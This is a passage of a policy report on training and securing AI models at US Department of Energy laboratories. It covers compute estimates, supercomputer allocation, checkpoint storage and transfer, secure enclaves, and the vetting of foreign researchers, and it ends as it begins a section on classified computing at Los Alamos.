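For each token, training takes about two operations per active parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make the prediction, and about four more to calculate how the weights should change.

Suppose a laboratory trains a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^24 operations. These figures are illustrative, not GS1's specifications. Thirty billion active parameters is plausible for a trillion-parameter model, since one with the same proportions as Trinity Large would have about 32 billion. Dash and colleagues also used 20 trillion tokens in their example for Frontier.

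The table applies the same rule to the models described above.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mula, 220-billion-parameter test | 10 billion | 100 billion | 6 × 10^21 |
| Mula, 7 billion parameters | 1.3 billion | 4 trillion | 3 × 10^22 |
| FORGE, largest model | 22.4 billion | 257 billion | 3 × 10^22 |
| AuroraGPT, 7 billion parameters | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10^22 |
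| Illustrative mixture-of-experts model | 30 billion | 20 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| Trillion-parameter model with every parameter active | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 |

If the laboratory had 10,000 current accelerators (GPUs or similar chips), each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, they would together perform 10^19 operations a second. Training the illustrative model would then take 360,000 seconds, or about four days, and a run of 10^26 operations would take about 116 days.

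The sustained speed is the most doubtful assumption. It is about 45 per cent of the theoretical 16-bit peak of one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but the Oak Ridge team managed 32 per cent on Frontier. At 32 per cent, the longer run would take about 160 days. Faster but less precise 8-bit arithmetic could shorten that time. The example also assumes that one project gets the whole machine and that nothing breaks. It leaves out failed runs, small experiments and the reinforcement learning that follows the main training.

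Commercial developers have made very capable models with this much computing or less. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier. A laboratory with 10,000 modern accelerators could therefore match the training computation of most of that year's Claude models in about four months.

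With the same amount of computation, a national laboratory would probably get a worse model than Anthropic. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and Anthropic does not publish all of its methods. The laboratories also have far less experience with long training runs. But lack of hardware no longer explains why their language models are so small. AuroraGPT was trained with fewer than 10^23 operations, on a small part of the available machine.

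### The open machines

Frontier and Aurora are open to researchers now. DOE and its suppliers announced the other five machines in 2025, and the table gives the planned dates from those announcements.

| Machine | Laboratory | Main accelerators | Status or planned date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | About 37,600 AMD MI250X | In use |
| Aurora | Argonne | 63,744 Intel Max 1550 | Open to researchers since January 2025 |
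| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD MI355X | Planned for early 2026 |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Planned for the first half of 2026 |
| Doudna | Berkeley | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Planned for late 2026 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | Delivery planned for 2028, users in 2029 |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | No firm date in the announcement |

The planned dates are uncertain. DOE once expected Aurora in 2021, but researchers did not get general access until January 2025, according to insideHPC's *Argonne Releases Aurora Exascale Supercomputer to Researchers* (2025). Lux and Equinox should be running by now if they kept to schedule. Even after a machine arrives, it may need months of testing before outside users can log in.

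Equinox is similar to the machine in the worked example. If Solstice has ten times as many accelerators and runs them as efficiently, it could complete 10^26 operations in about 12 days. The older machines would take longer. All of Frontier would need about 250 days at the speed per GPU that Dash and colleagues measured. Aurora would need about four months if it sustained 32 per cent of the peak speed given in *AERIS*, but training a language model across the whole machine could be much less efficient. This is partly because using more GPUs usually means processing more text between updates to the weights, and Dash and colleagues warned that very large batches could make training unstable.

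In practice the main limit is access to computing time. Climate scientists, chemists and hundreds of other research groups use the same machines, and a four-month run on all of Aurora would leave them unable to use it. DOE could decide that one model was worth the disruption, or it could spread the run over a year or more on part of the machine, which would leave checkpoints in storage throughout.

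### Which weights need to stay secret

DOE has published FORGE's weights, intends to publish GS1's and will probably publish AuroraGPT's, so the weights need no protection from theft after release. Before release, the main danger is that someone could tamper with them and plant hidden behaviour in a model that laboratories across the country then install. Users also need a way to check that they have downloaded the genuine version.

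Models that DOE does not publish need lasting protection, especially if their training data are sensitive. These likely include the NNSA's tuned reasoning models and models trained on veterans' health records. Their weights must stay secret for as long as the information in them must, which could be decades for a weapons model.

Laboratories also need to protect the models that companies lend them, even if no laboratory data went into those models. The clearest case is the OpenAI models on Venado, a classified supercomputer at Los Alamos. The weights belong to OpenAI and a thief could use them for any purpose, so the laboratory has to protect them from the day they arrive until it deletes the last copy.

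Further training can move a model from one of these groups to another, so DOE's shared repository will need to record what went into each version as well as the name of the model it came from.

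## How outside users reach the open supercomputers, and who holds their checkpoints

Outside researchers also train models on the laboratories' open supercomputers, and DOE's disks store their unreleased checkpoints during the work. In December 2024, a group from the University of Maryland, Lawrence Livermore and several institutes in Tübingen, Germany, used Frontier to train a language model with 3.5 billion parameters. The run used nearly twice as much computing as the training of Argonne's main AuroraGPT model.

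Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* why such a small model needed so much computation to train. Most language models pass each token once through a stack of layers. This one sends the token through the same few layers repeatedly, so it can do more work on a hard question without having more weights or writing out its reasoning. On a set of school maths problems, the finished model solved about 42 per cent with 32 passes and none with a single pass. Because of the repetition, training takes close to as much computation as it would for an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters, or about 1.5 × 10^23 operations for 795 billion tokens.

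The team used 4,096 GPUs, about 5 per cent of Frontier, in 21 segments of up to 12 hours each. Between segments, other users' jobs ran and the partly trained model existed only as a checkpoint on disk. The team kept about 350 checkpoints, or roughly one for every 40 minutes of running. At four bytes per weight, they would together take up about 5 terabytes, or about three times that with the data needed to resume training.

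### How outsiders get computing time

DOE divides time on Frontier and Aurora among three programmes. It measures awards in node-hours. A node-hour is the use of one node for one hour.

| Programme | Share of time | Typical award | Main basis for selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | Up to 60 per cent | 500,000 to 2 million node-hours | Scientific impact |
| ALCC | 10 to 30 per cent | Medium to large | DOE's mission and priorities |
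| Director's discretionary | About 10 per cent | 15,000 to 20,000 node-hours on Frontier | Preparing for larger projects |

INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment) is the largest program that gives outside users time on the open supercomputers. Applications for 2027 closed in June 2026. An international panel of experts ranks the proposals for scientific merit and potential impact, while staff at the two computing centres check whether each team's software can use the machine well. Managers from the centres then choose the winners. INCITE's listed criteria also include the team's qualifications and the amount of time requested. The centre considers security separately, when it reviews what data a project will use.

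INCITE accepted most proposals for 2024, making 75 awards from 108 submissions, according to HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects*. One award gave a Maryland team 600,000 node-hours on Frontier. It probably supplied the computing time for the recurrent model, since Abhinav Bhatele and Tom Goldstein worked on both projects and the paper credits INCITE. The training run would have used at most 129,000 node-hours, about a fifth of the award. Bhatele said the team wanted to "democratize" the training of very large models and would publish its work as open source, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Team Wins DOE Award to Advance AI Using Supercomputers*.

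The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF, 2026) announced that there were again 75 winners for 2026. Winners need not be American. For example, a project led from Sorbonne University, with partners at Qubit Pharmaceuticals, received 1.3 million node-hours on Aurora to build foundation models for drug discovery (INCITE, 2026).

The largest ordinary awards are big enough to train large language models. At the speed per GPU that Dash and colleagues measured on Frontier, 2 million node-hours provide about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, almost exactly what the previous section's illustrative mixture-of-experts model, with perhaps a trillion parameters, would need. Such a model might run less efficiently, and a reviewer would want to know its scientific purpose, but an outside team could plausibly win enough computing time to train one through the normal competition.

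The ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), named after DOE's Advanced Scientific Computing Research programme, supports work that serves DOE's mission, the goals of its programme offices and national interests such as economic competitiveness, as described in ALCF's *Now Open 2026-2027 ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge ALCC CFP*. AI projects qualify, and applicants can request time on Perlmutter, the current machine at Berkeley's computing centre, according to DOE Office of Science's *Proposal Submission Information*. Applicants can now ask for one to three years. Projects that use their time too slowly will lose some of it, according to DOE Office of Science's *FAQ Detail*.

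The laboratories award discretionary time themselves and take applications all year. Most of it goes to teams that need to test their software before they apply for more. A typical Frontier award would cover about half the training of the largest FORGE model.

Genesis projects will need time on the same machines, because DOE has promised the winners access to its supercomputers. In the breakdown that INCITE (2026) gave prospective applicants, the three existing programmes already take up all the time. The discretionary programme's tenth includes the centres' own "strategic programs", so some Genesis work could fit there. Time for a large training run would have to come out of INCITE's or ALCC's share, unless DOE used one of its newer machines.

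### From award to login

Researchers who receive an award must still complete other steps before they can log in. At Oak Ridge, the lead researcher signs an agreement, and the laboratory's export-control staff check the project for sensitive or proprietary data. If they find any, the security team arranges a call to discuss how to protect it. The researcher also goes through the laboratory's personnel system, which can take 15 days or more, according to OLCF's *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?*.

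This review happens before training begins, which suits a conventional simulation because a team modelling a jet engine knows roughly what its output will be. Reviewers of an AI project can examine the training data and the stated purpose, but nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do. The lead researcher is responsible for anything that emerges later. OLCF's published policies ban classified information and anything on the design of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and hold researchers "strictly responsible" for knowing whether their projects generate it. Few university AI groups are likely to have someone qualified to judge this.

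The researcher's institution must also sign a user agreement with UT-Battelle, the contractor that runs Oak Ridge. Under the version for non-proprietary work, users promise to obey export-control law, report inventions and do their best to publish their results. A company that wants to keep its results private can sign a proprietary agreement and pay the full cost of the machine time. INCITE puts both kinds of proposal through the same scientific review.

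Each member of the team then applies for an account, which the lead researcher must approve. Foreign nationals go through a further check. Oak Ridge requires proof of identity before it activates a login token, and OLCF's *Documents and Forms* includes a form for a notary to complete. To log in, the user enters a PIN and a single-use code from the token.

One-time codes make a stolen password much less useful. They protect less well when an intruder controls the user's computer, because the intruder can take over the session after the user logs in. OLCF disables accounts unused for six months and makes every user reapply each year, which reduces the number of forgotten accounts.

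### Who can read a checkpoint

A logged-in user reaches Orion, Frontier's shared disk system, which holds up to 679 petabytes of users' files. Separation between projects depends mainly on permissions, the settings that control who may open a file or folder. OLCF's *Data Storage and Transfers* describes three working areas for each ordinary project. By default, only the individual user can open Member Work, while everyone on the project can open Project Work. World Work is for sharing data between projects, and any user of the system can potentially read the files in it.

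OLCF makes users responsible for choosing the right settings. A researcher who puts a checkpoint in World Work for a colleague on another project may also be giving a competitor access to it. Most users rely on Globus for large transfers. Files that arrive through it are readable by everyone, so only the permissions on the surrounding folder keep other users out.

Permissions do not restrict administrators with "root" privileges, the highest level of control over a computer. At OLCF, these administrators include employees and authorised vendor staff, who can read all data on the system and log in as any user. OLCF promises that its employees will not generally discuss a user's data with unauthorised people or give them access to the files, unless the owner asks for a change of ownership or OLCF suspects misuse, crime or a security violation. No technical barrier enforces this promise. Encrypting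 stored checkpoints would help a little, but the software has to decrypt the weights to train the model, and an administrator could copy them then.

OLCF promises less about intruders. It "makes no guarantee" that another person can't read, change or delete a user's data if a system fails or someone acts maliciously. INCITE similarly tells applicants that the two centres cannot guarantee zero risk. Both centres follow the moderate baseline of the federal government's standard catalogue of security controls, with some substitutions. Agencies use that baseline where a breach would do serious harm, and a stricter one where the harm could be severe or catastrophic. Moderate protection is reasonable for most unpublished science, but whether it would be enough for a very capable model depends on who wants to steal it.

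### Who owns the file

The government owns the disks, but not necessarily the weights stored on them. According to OLCF's summary of the user agreement, the researcher's institution can claim title to inventions, while the government keeps certain rights. A weight file looks more like data than an invention, so its ownership probably depends on the data terms of the full agreement and on the university's own rules. Collaborators from four or five institutions would be wise to agree on who owns a model before they start training it.

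In practice, control of the files matters more than legal ownership. OLCF's rules on control are not entirely consistent. One passage treats files in a member's private folder as project data, which OLCF can reassign to another user at the lead researcher's request. Another says that staff will not generally override a member's permissions to give the lead researcher access. When someone leaves, OLCF may pass that person's files to users on "the same or similar project". Most teams will never test these rules, but a team that had fallen out over whether to publish a model might.

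### Deletion, archives and the copies that remain

OLCF does not intend Orion for long-term storage. It automatically deletes files that nobody has read or changed for 90 days and makes no backups of the working areas. NERSC, Berkeley's computing centre, has a similar policy for Perlmutter's temporary storage, which it designed partly for checkpoints, and suspends users who repeatedly try to evade deletion. The deletions are meant to free space, but they also limit how long forgotten checkpoints remain available to an intruder.

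Ordinary projects without export restrictions can move files to Kronos, an archive of disks and tape, where each project may store 200 terabytes. That is ample for the Maryland model but tight for a model with a trillion parameters. A full checkpoint of the larger model might use 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes in all, with two bytes for the working weights, four for a more precise copy and four for each of the Adam optimizer's two running averages. A working area with the standard 50-terabyte limit would hold three such checkpoints, and the project's archive space would hold 14. A team that wanted to keep more would need a higher limit or would have to send checkpoints elsewhere during the run.

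When a project ends, its members lose access to the processors but have 30 more days to retrieve their files. OLCF's general policy is to delete any remaining files 90 days after the end date. For sensitive projects, all data must be removed within 30 days. OLCF advises researchers to arrange an outside copy before the project finishes. It shut down its previous archive on 31 January 2025, less than two months after most of the Maryland run took place, and can no longer recover anything left there.

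Deletion at Oak Ridge does not affect copies that researchers have already taken. Geiping and colleagues released their training data, code and a selection of checkpoints. They initially posted eight intermediate checkpoints on the model's page, *Huginn-0125*, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They offered others on request while they looked for somewhere to host all 350 or so, and later set up a separate public repository there for checkpoints from the Frontier run.

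This was sensible for a research model that the team always meant to share. A team that needed to protect its weights would need somewhere equally secure to store them after Frontier. A university storage server could easily be the least secure place they are ever kept, and DOE's controls on Frontier would not protect them there.

### How quickly the files can leave

The Energy Sciences Network (ESnet), which Berkeley Lab runs, connects DOE's laboratories to each other, to universities and to research networks abroad. Since a 2022 upgrade, its main connections have run at 400 gigabits a second or more. Researchers need such speeds because one climate simulation or particle-physics experiment can produce far more data than a large language model's weight file contains.

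A fast network is not enough if an ordinary firewall stands at the laboratory's edge. Most firewalls inspect large numbers of small connections, such as email and web pages. When one huge transfer arrives faster than the firewall can inspect it, the firewall drops some of the packets into which the file has been divided. The sending computer interprets the loss as congestion and slows down, and over long distances it takes a long time to speed up again. A standard approximation for older versions of TCP, the protocol that controls most transfers, is:

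**maximum speed ≈ packet size ÷ (round-trip time × √share of packets lost)**

With packets of 1,460 bytes (11,680 bits), a round trip of 60 milliseconds (roughly right for Tennessee to California) and one lost packet in 10,000, the formula gives 11,680 ÷ (0.06 × 0.01), or about 19 million bits a second. At that speed, two terabytes would take more than nine days, however fast the cable was. Newer versions of TCP and programs that split a file across many connections handle lost packets better, but even rare losses can waste much of an expensive network's capacity.

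ESnet's engineers developed a design called the Science DMZ to avoid the problem. DMZ stands for demilitarised zone, the network security term for a separate area between an organisation's internal network and the internet. In a Science DMZ, computers used only to transfer data sit near the edge of the laboratory's network, on a path that avoids the office firewall. Routers still block traffic from unapproved addresses or to unapproved services. Monitoring software examines a copy of the traffic, so inspection does not slow the transfer.

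Oak Ridge has dedicated transfer machines, which OLCF has tuned for long distances. With Globus, a user logs in to a website, selects the files and a destination, and starts the transfer. The destination may be another laboratory's storage system, a university server or the user's own laptop. The user gets an email when the transfer is done.

The transfer time in seconds is eight times the file size in bytes, divided by the network speed in bits per second. Two terabytes at 10 gigabits a second takes 1.6 × 10^13 ÷ 10^10, or 1,600 seconds.

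| Files | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 100 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland model, four bytes per weight | 14 GB | 11 seconds | About 1 second |
| All its checkpoints, weights only | 4.9 TB | 65 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| Trillion-parameter model, two bytes per weight | 2 TB | 27 minutes | Under 3 minutes |
| Trillion-parameter model, full checkpoint | 14 TB | About 3 hours | 19 minutes |

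These are best cases, because many transfers share the network and the disks at the receiving end are often slower than the connection. A thief with an ordinary one-gigabit line could still copy the two-terabyte file overnight, in about four and a half hours.

The speed leaves security staff little time to react, but telling theft from normal work is a more serious problem. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can treat any outgoing transfer of two terabytes as an emergency, whereas researchers at an open supercomputer centre routinely send out that much data, on the centre's advice. Someone who had taken over a legitimate user's session could make the transfer with the usual tools. Staff might still notice an unfamiliar destination or a user who suddenly copied every checkpoint in a project.

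DOE could make theft harder by limiting how much data each account can transfer out. But a limit low enough to protect a large weight file would also stop astronomers and climate scientists from collecting their results. The limits would have to vary by project, and someone would first have to identify which projects have weights that need protecting.

### Open by design, with stricter areas inside

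DOE built these centres to be widely accessible. OLCF's *INCITE 2027 Call for Proposals* (2026) describes INCITE as the main way for the scientific community to use the country's fastest open science supercomputers, and invites researchers from universities, government laboratories and industry. Non-proprietary users agree to try to publish their findings. Someone who stole the Maryland model in December 2024 would have had it perhaps two months before anyone could download it for free, so tight security for such a project would have slowed the researchers and protected almost nothing.

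This is a good defence of the normal arrangements, and it probably covers most of the AI work on these machines today. It is weaker for companies that pay to keep their results private, and for academic teams that publish a paper but withhold the weights, which could still satisfy the promise to publish. It would fail if a team discovered halfway through training that its model had dangerous abilities, because dozens of checkpoints might already be in a folder that every project member could copy.

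Oak Ridge does offer stricter conditions to projects that need them. It has three levels, which Fuson described in a presentation to OLCF users, plus a password-only system for training and other light use.

| Level | Intended for | Login | Sharing with other projects | Archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, category 1 | Work without export restrictions | PIN and one-time code | Allowed | Yes |
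| Moderate, category 2 | Work with limited export restrictions | PIN and one-time code | Not allowed | No |
| Enhanced | Health records and arms-export data | PIN and one-time code, from approved network addresses only | Not allowed | No |

The enhanced level uses a security framework called CITADEL, which OLCF introduced in 2021 for Summit, Frontier's predecessor (OLCF, *NCCS Introduces CITADEL Security Framework*, 2021). It now works on Frontier too, so hospitals' research partners, for example, can use the country's biggest open machines without putting patient records on the shared disks. Josh Cunningham, who manages protected data at OLCF, says in *Arx2 storage system gets a powerful upgrade* (OLCF, 2025) that other centres have secure enclaves but that Oak Ridge's is fully integrated with a machine as powerful as Frontier.

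CITADEL projects run on Frontier's processors but have their own login machines, transfer machines and file system. A project cannot be partly inside CITADEL and partly outside it, according to OLCF's *Scalable Protected Infrastructure (SPI)*. If a user opens a home folder to other people, the system automatically closes it again. Users must keep sensitive details out of file names and job names, because the system does not encrypt those. Before a project starts, its institution must supply the network addresses from which people will connect.

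An AI team could reasonably keep unreleased weights there. CITADEL would prevent most accidental sharing, and an intruder with a stolen token would also need to connect from an approved address. It would protect less against insiders, since an authorised project member could still send a checkpoint to an approved computer and copy it from there. OLCF also says that root administrators can read all data, and it makes no exception for the enhanced level.

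It is less clear that a team would ever be told to use Citadel. OLCF's *Citadel User Guide* lists health records, personal information, material covered by arms-export rules, and other data that "require privacy". A powerful model trained on public text does not fit the first three categories, though OLCF could accept it under the last. The team would probably have to ask to use Citadel, and would give up the archive and easy collaboration by doing so. INCITE invites applicants to discuss special security needs with the centres, but says a researcher's own funder may have to provide any protection beyond what the centres normally offer.

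## Access by foreign researchers

Foreign scientists need approval from the Department of Energy (DOE) to visit a laboratory, work at one or log in to its computers from abroad, even if the work is unclassified. The current rules are in DOE's order *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), which replaced a 2021 version on 31 March 2026 and became part of Fermilab's contract two days later. The order applies to everyone without US citizenship, including green-card holders, but not to naturalised citizens or dual citizens of the US and another country.

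### From request to approval

The amount of checking depends mainly on the applicant's country. DOE keeps a list of sensitive countries, which Berkeley Lab (2026) shares only with people who have a laboratory email address. Part of the list is public. DOE's *Countries of Risk* lists China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Belarus. The full list also includes the countries that the State Department considers state sponsors of terrorism, and a group of "other designated countries".

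A person counts as a national of a country of risk if they were born there, hold its citizenship, or work for or represent an organisation based there. A Canadian citizen born in Shanghai therefore goes through the same checks as a Chinese citizen.

If a laboratory wants to hire a Chinese chemist, she fills in a questionnaire about her education, her last ten years of work, her patents, and all her published papers and their co-authors. She must also disclose any money she has received from the Chinese government in the past seven years, any service in its military or intelligence agencies, and any close relatives who work for the government. Laboratory staff enter the request in a DOE database that only US citizens can use.

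DOE's counterintelligence office arranges an "indices check", in which other government agencies search their records for information about the applicant. Local counterintelligence officers advise on the case, and a US citizen authorized by DOE decides whether to approve access. Approval lasts for up to two years for people from sensitive countries and up to four for most others. First-time applicants without a green card who come from state sponsors of terrorism need approval from the energy secretary, the deputy secretary or an under secretary.

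DOE tightened the timing of vetting for foreign researchers in late 2025. Jefferson Lab (2025), a nuclear physics laboratory in Virginia, told its staff that vetting people from the riskiest countries would take 45 days instead of seven and had to finish before they arrived. Berkeley Lab asks for 60 days and reports that reviews take almost that long. Its approval does not carry over to other laboratories.

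The open supercomputers are user facilities, so some outside users get easier access terms. The table shows when the indices check must be finished.

| Applicant's connection | Job, visit or other access | Research under a user agreement at an open user facility |
|---|---|---|
| Country of risk or state sponsor of terrorism | Before access | Before access |
| Other sensitive country | Before access | Can finish after access begins |
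| Any other country | Usually no check for non-sensitive work | Usually no check for non-sensitive work |

An indices check can find only what the agencies already know. It may catch someone with a recorded link to a foreign intelligence service, but is much less likely to catch someone with a clean record or someone a foreign service approaches after the check. DOE repeats the check every two years, which helps a little.

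### Where AI sits in the risk matrix

Applicants from the five countries of risk may face a further review, depending on the subject of their work. The Department of Energy's *The Science & Technology (S&T) Risk Matrix* (2026) sorts research in six fields, including AI and supercomputing, into three colours. Green topics need no extra controls, and yellow topics are on a watch list. Red topics are "restricted" because sharing them with a country of risk could significantly harm American economic or competitive interests.

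If the Chinese chemist's job involved a red topic, the local DOE office would first have to agree to consider her. The laboratory would then have to explain how her access would benefit the United States, DOE's counterintelligence office would vet her more deeply, and an under secretary would decide. Chinese nationals can therefore still be approved to work on red topics, at least outside the weapons laboratories.

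The public version of the matrix shows only the green and yellow entries, so outsiders can't see which AI work is red. The 2022 version sorted AI research largely by its use, such as control systems or national security. The new version sorts it into algorithms and software, data, and models, but a model's colour still depends mostly on its subject. For example, a model that imitates a yellow battery experiment is yellow, and research that trains a model on restricted data is also restricted.

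General AI research of the kind scientists normally publish is green. A few entries are yellow regardless of subject, including software expected to speed up training on the latest GPUs by an "order of magnitude". DOE lets reviewers interpret that phrase and suggests that a factor of two could sometimes be enough.

A large language model trained on published text would therefore most likely be green. The public entries set no threshold for a model's size, training computation or test scores, although the entries for quantum computers use exact numbers, such as 2,000 qubits. DOE asks reviewers to watch for models whose abilities go well beyond their training data, but the AI section deliberately leaves out "security concerns, such as dual-use technologies". A model would not become red just for being very good at cyberattacks, and DOE would have to rely on classification or export controls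 to restrict it. The version that laboratories use may have a red entry for advanced AI, but the public text gives no indication of one.

Some AI safety research is treated more cautiously than the models themselves. In the biology section, tests of a model's scientific ability are green, while tests of its risks and safeguards against its misuse for national security threats are yellow. The extra caution is understandable, because a good test of whether a model can help design a pathogen may itself contain information useful to someone trying to design one.

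Even a red entry for advanced AI would not affect most outside users of Frontier and Aurora, because the order exempts research under a user agreement at the open user facilities from the matrix review. A Chinese doctoral student who joined an American university's project on Frontier would need a completed indices check before getting an account, but the project would not need a matrix review. Oak Ridge's export-control staff would still review the project's data.

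The exemption makes sense for a physicist who brings her own research and plans to publish it, but less sense for a project that may produce a powerful model. DOE acknowledges in the background notes to the matrix that a large allocation on one of the fastest machines can give a competitive advantage even if the computation is not sensitive. It addresses this by checking the users, through secure logins and some background screening of foreign nationals.

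### What the 2025 figures show

In June 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee, the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and energy committees, wrote to Energy Secretary Chris Wright about Chinese nationals at the laboratories. The letter, which appears in full in the Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026), gives DOE's own figures for fiscal year 2025:

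- about 1,900 short visits
- about 1,300 long-term research assignments
- about 2,100 jobs
- more than 5,000 uses of user facilities, in person or remotely.

The senators called this a "systemic exposure" of the laboratories. The figures cover permitted access, most of which was probably to research that the scientists intended to publish. Despite the press release's headline, the figures are not evidence of theft. A student who measured a crystal with an X-ray beam and published the results would be counted the same way as one who copied a colleague's unreleased model.

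The figures also don't show how many people were involved. One scientist may have used a facility several times, or held a job and also used a facility, so adding the four numbers together would be misleading. An earlier count from Senator Joni Ernst's office, covering September 2021 to August 2024, is similarly unclear. The Washington Free Beacon described the total of nearly 30,000 as "trips", but quoted a New York Post report that 28,028 Chinese nationals had visited. MeriTalk, citing an earlier letter from senators, reported that 3,200 Chinese nationals were approved for access in fiscal year 2024. These counts measure different things, so they can't show whether access is rising or falling.

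The June letter does not break the numbers down by laboratory or subject, or separate supercomputer users from users of X-ray machines and particle accelerators. It does not define "Chinese national", which under DOE's order could include someone who was born in China but is now a citizen of another country. The senators asked Wright how many of these people, if any, had access to controlled technology, so they evidently did not know. The numbers are for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, before DOE tightened its vetting.

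The figures do show roughly how many people DOE has to judge correctly. The 2,100 employees are about 2 per cent of the roughly 100,000 people who work for contractors at the laboratories and other sites. If one in a thousand of the 2,100 worked for a foreign intelligence service, there would be two spies, and even one could do serious damage. The letter contains no evidence on whether the true share is higher, lower or zero.

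### The ban at the weapons laboratories and the wider bills

Section 3112(c) of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which became law in December 2024, generally bars citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. According to DOE's implementing order, the ban also covers nuclear weapons plants and sites that support the navy's nuclear propulsion. Areas open to the public are exempt.

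Laboratory directors cannot approve exceptions to the ban. The energy secretary, or the head of the NNSA for its own sites, must grant a waiver for each person and certify to Congress's defence committees that admitting them serves national security. The order has no general exception for green-card holders. Unlike DOE's vetting rules, the ban does not depend on birthplace, so it would not automatically exclude a Canadian born in Shanghai.

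This ban does not cover the open supercomputers at Oak Ridge, Argonne and Berkeley, because those are Office of Science laboratories. Two later proposals would cover them.

| Measure | Countries | Laboratories | Exceptions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 defence act | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | The three weapons laboratories, plus other sites | Waiver certified to Congress | In force |
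| GATE Act, March 2025 | The same four and Cuba | All 17 | Waiver from DOE and the intelligence community | In committee in June 2026 |
| Harrigan–Cotton bill, August 2026 | The same four and Cuba | All 17 | Energy secretary's approval, with notice to Congress within 30 days | Newly proposed in mid-August 2026 |

Cotton introduced the first of them, the U.S. Senate's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2025), with four Republican cosponsors. It would cover both visitors and employees, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Colleagues* (2025). Lee's office gave the sponsors' account of the delay in June 2026, saying that Democrats on the energy committee were blocking the bill.

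The August bill, from Cotton and Representative Pat Harrigan, would let the energy secretary admit someone only after consulting DOE's intelligence chief, and only if the benefits outweighed the risks to national security and the economy. This description of the terms comes from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026), which was summarising the Free Beacon's report. Both bills will lapse if they have not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

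### Vetting or exclusion

The best argument for a ban is that vetting examines a person's past, so it cannot detect pressure that they may come under later. Cotton and Lee's letter describes China's National Intelligence Law as obliging every Chinese citizen, wherever they live, to cooperate with the intelligence services on demand. If that is right, a Chinese chemist could pass a background check before starting work and later receive a demand that she could not safely refuse, particularly if her parents lived in China.

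Foreign governments can also recruit scientists after they leave the labs. DOE's order describes talent programmes that offer money, titles or better jobs, and warns that some of them seek unpublished data and methods. Even without stealing files, a former employee who spent three years keeping large training runs stable can be useful, because they know which settings fail and which data to distrust, details that papers often leave out. DOE recognises the value of such tacit knowledge in AI research in its matrix.

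The Genesis Mission strengthens these arguments because it will put data and models from many laboratories on one platform. In January 2026, Cotton, Lee and nine other Republican senators urged Wright to act against Chinese access that they said was compromising American AI innovation (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported that the senators wanted DOE to expel thousands of Chinese nationals, including US residents.

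Most of the research, however, is not secret. Berkeley Lab's *Research Data Security* says most of the lab's work falls outside the matrix's restrictions. DOE does not require approval for access to non-sensitive information that is already public, because, according to its *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program Frequently Asked Questions*, everyone already has it.

A ban on foreign nationals would also miss American insiders. Wen Ho Lee, the Los Alamos scientist whom prosecutors charged in 1999 with mishandling weapons files, was a US citizen. A ban on visitors would not control what laboratory staff do elsewhere, either. In March 2025 Senator Mike Lee, chair of the Senate Energy Committee, wrote to the directors of Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and Argonne about reports that lab researchers had used the Chinese military's supercomputers (ExchangeMonitor, *Senate Energy chair Lee seeks answers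 on lab researchers using Chinese computers*, 2025).

Individual vetting would let the laboratories keep recruiting abroad, which a ban would make harder. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) makes this case for American AI labs in general. The White House seems to share some of this concern about recruitment. In its August 2026 science strategy, it promises to attract and retain "top-tier global talent" in fields critical to national security, as reported in *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (Graham, 2026). In the previous year's National Security Strategy, it had argued that global talent undercut American workers.

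For research that will soon be public, individual vetting is a better policy than a ban, which would exclude useful scientists and protect almost nothing. The case for a ban is much stronger for weapons data and for unreleased models with dangerous abilities, because DOE could not recover a stolen copy. DOE could ban access to particular projects instead of whole laboratories, which is roughly how its red category already works. But it would first have to decide which AI models belong in that category and end the exemption for user-facility projects that train them.

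## Classified computing at the nuclear weapons laboratories

The nuclear weapons laboratories do their classified work on computers that university users and foreign visitors cannot log in to. Since 2025, one of these machines, Venado at Los Alamos, has run OpenAI's models. This is probably the best-known case of a company's model weights being on a classified government network.

### The layers of protection

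A physicist who wants to use a classified computer at Los Alamos usually needs a Q clearance and a work-related reason to see the data. DOE divides its most sensitive weapons data into numbered categories called Sigmas, and staff need separate approval for each one. Sigma 14, for example, covers ways to set off a weapon without authority or stop it from working. Administrators enforce these limits with permissions, much as Oak Ridge does on Frontier, but everyone on the classified system has had a background investigation.

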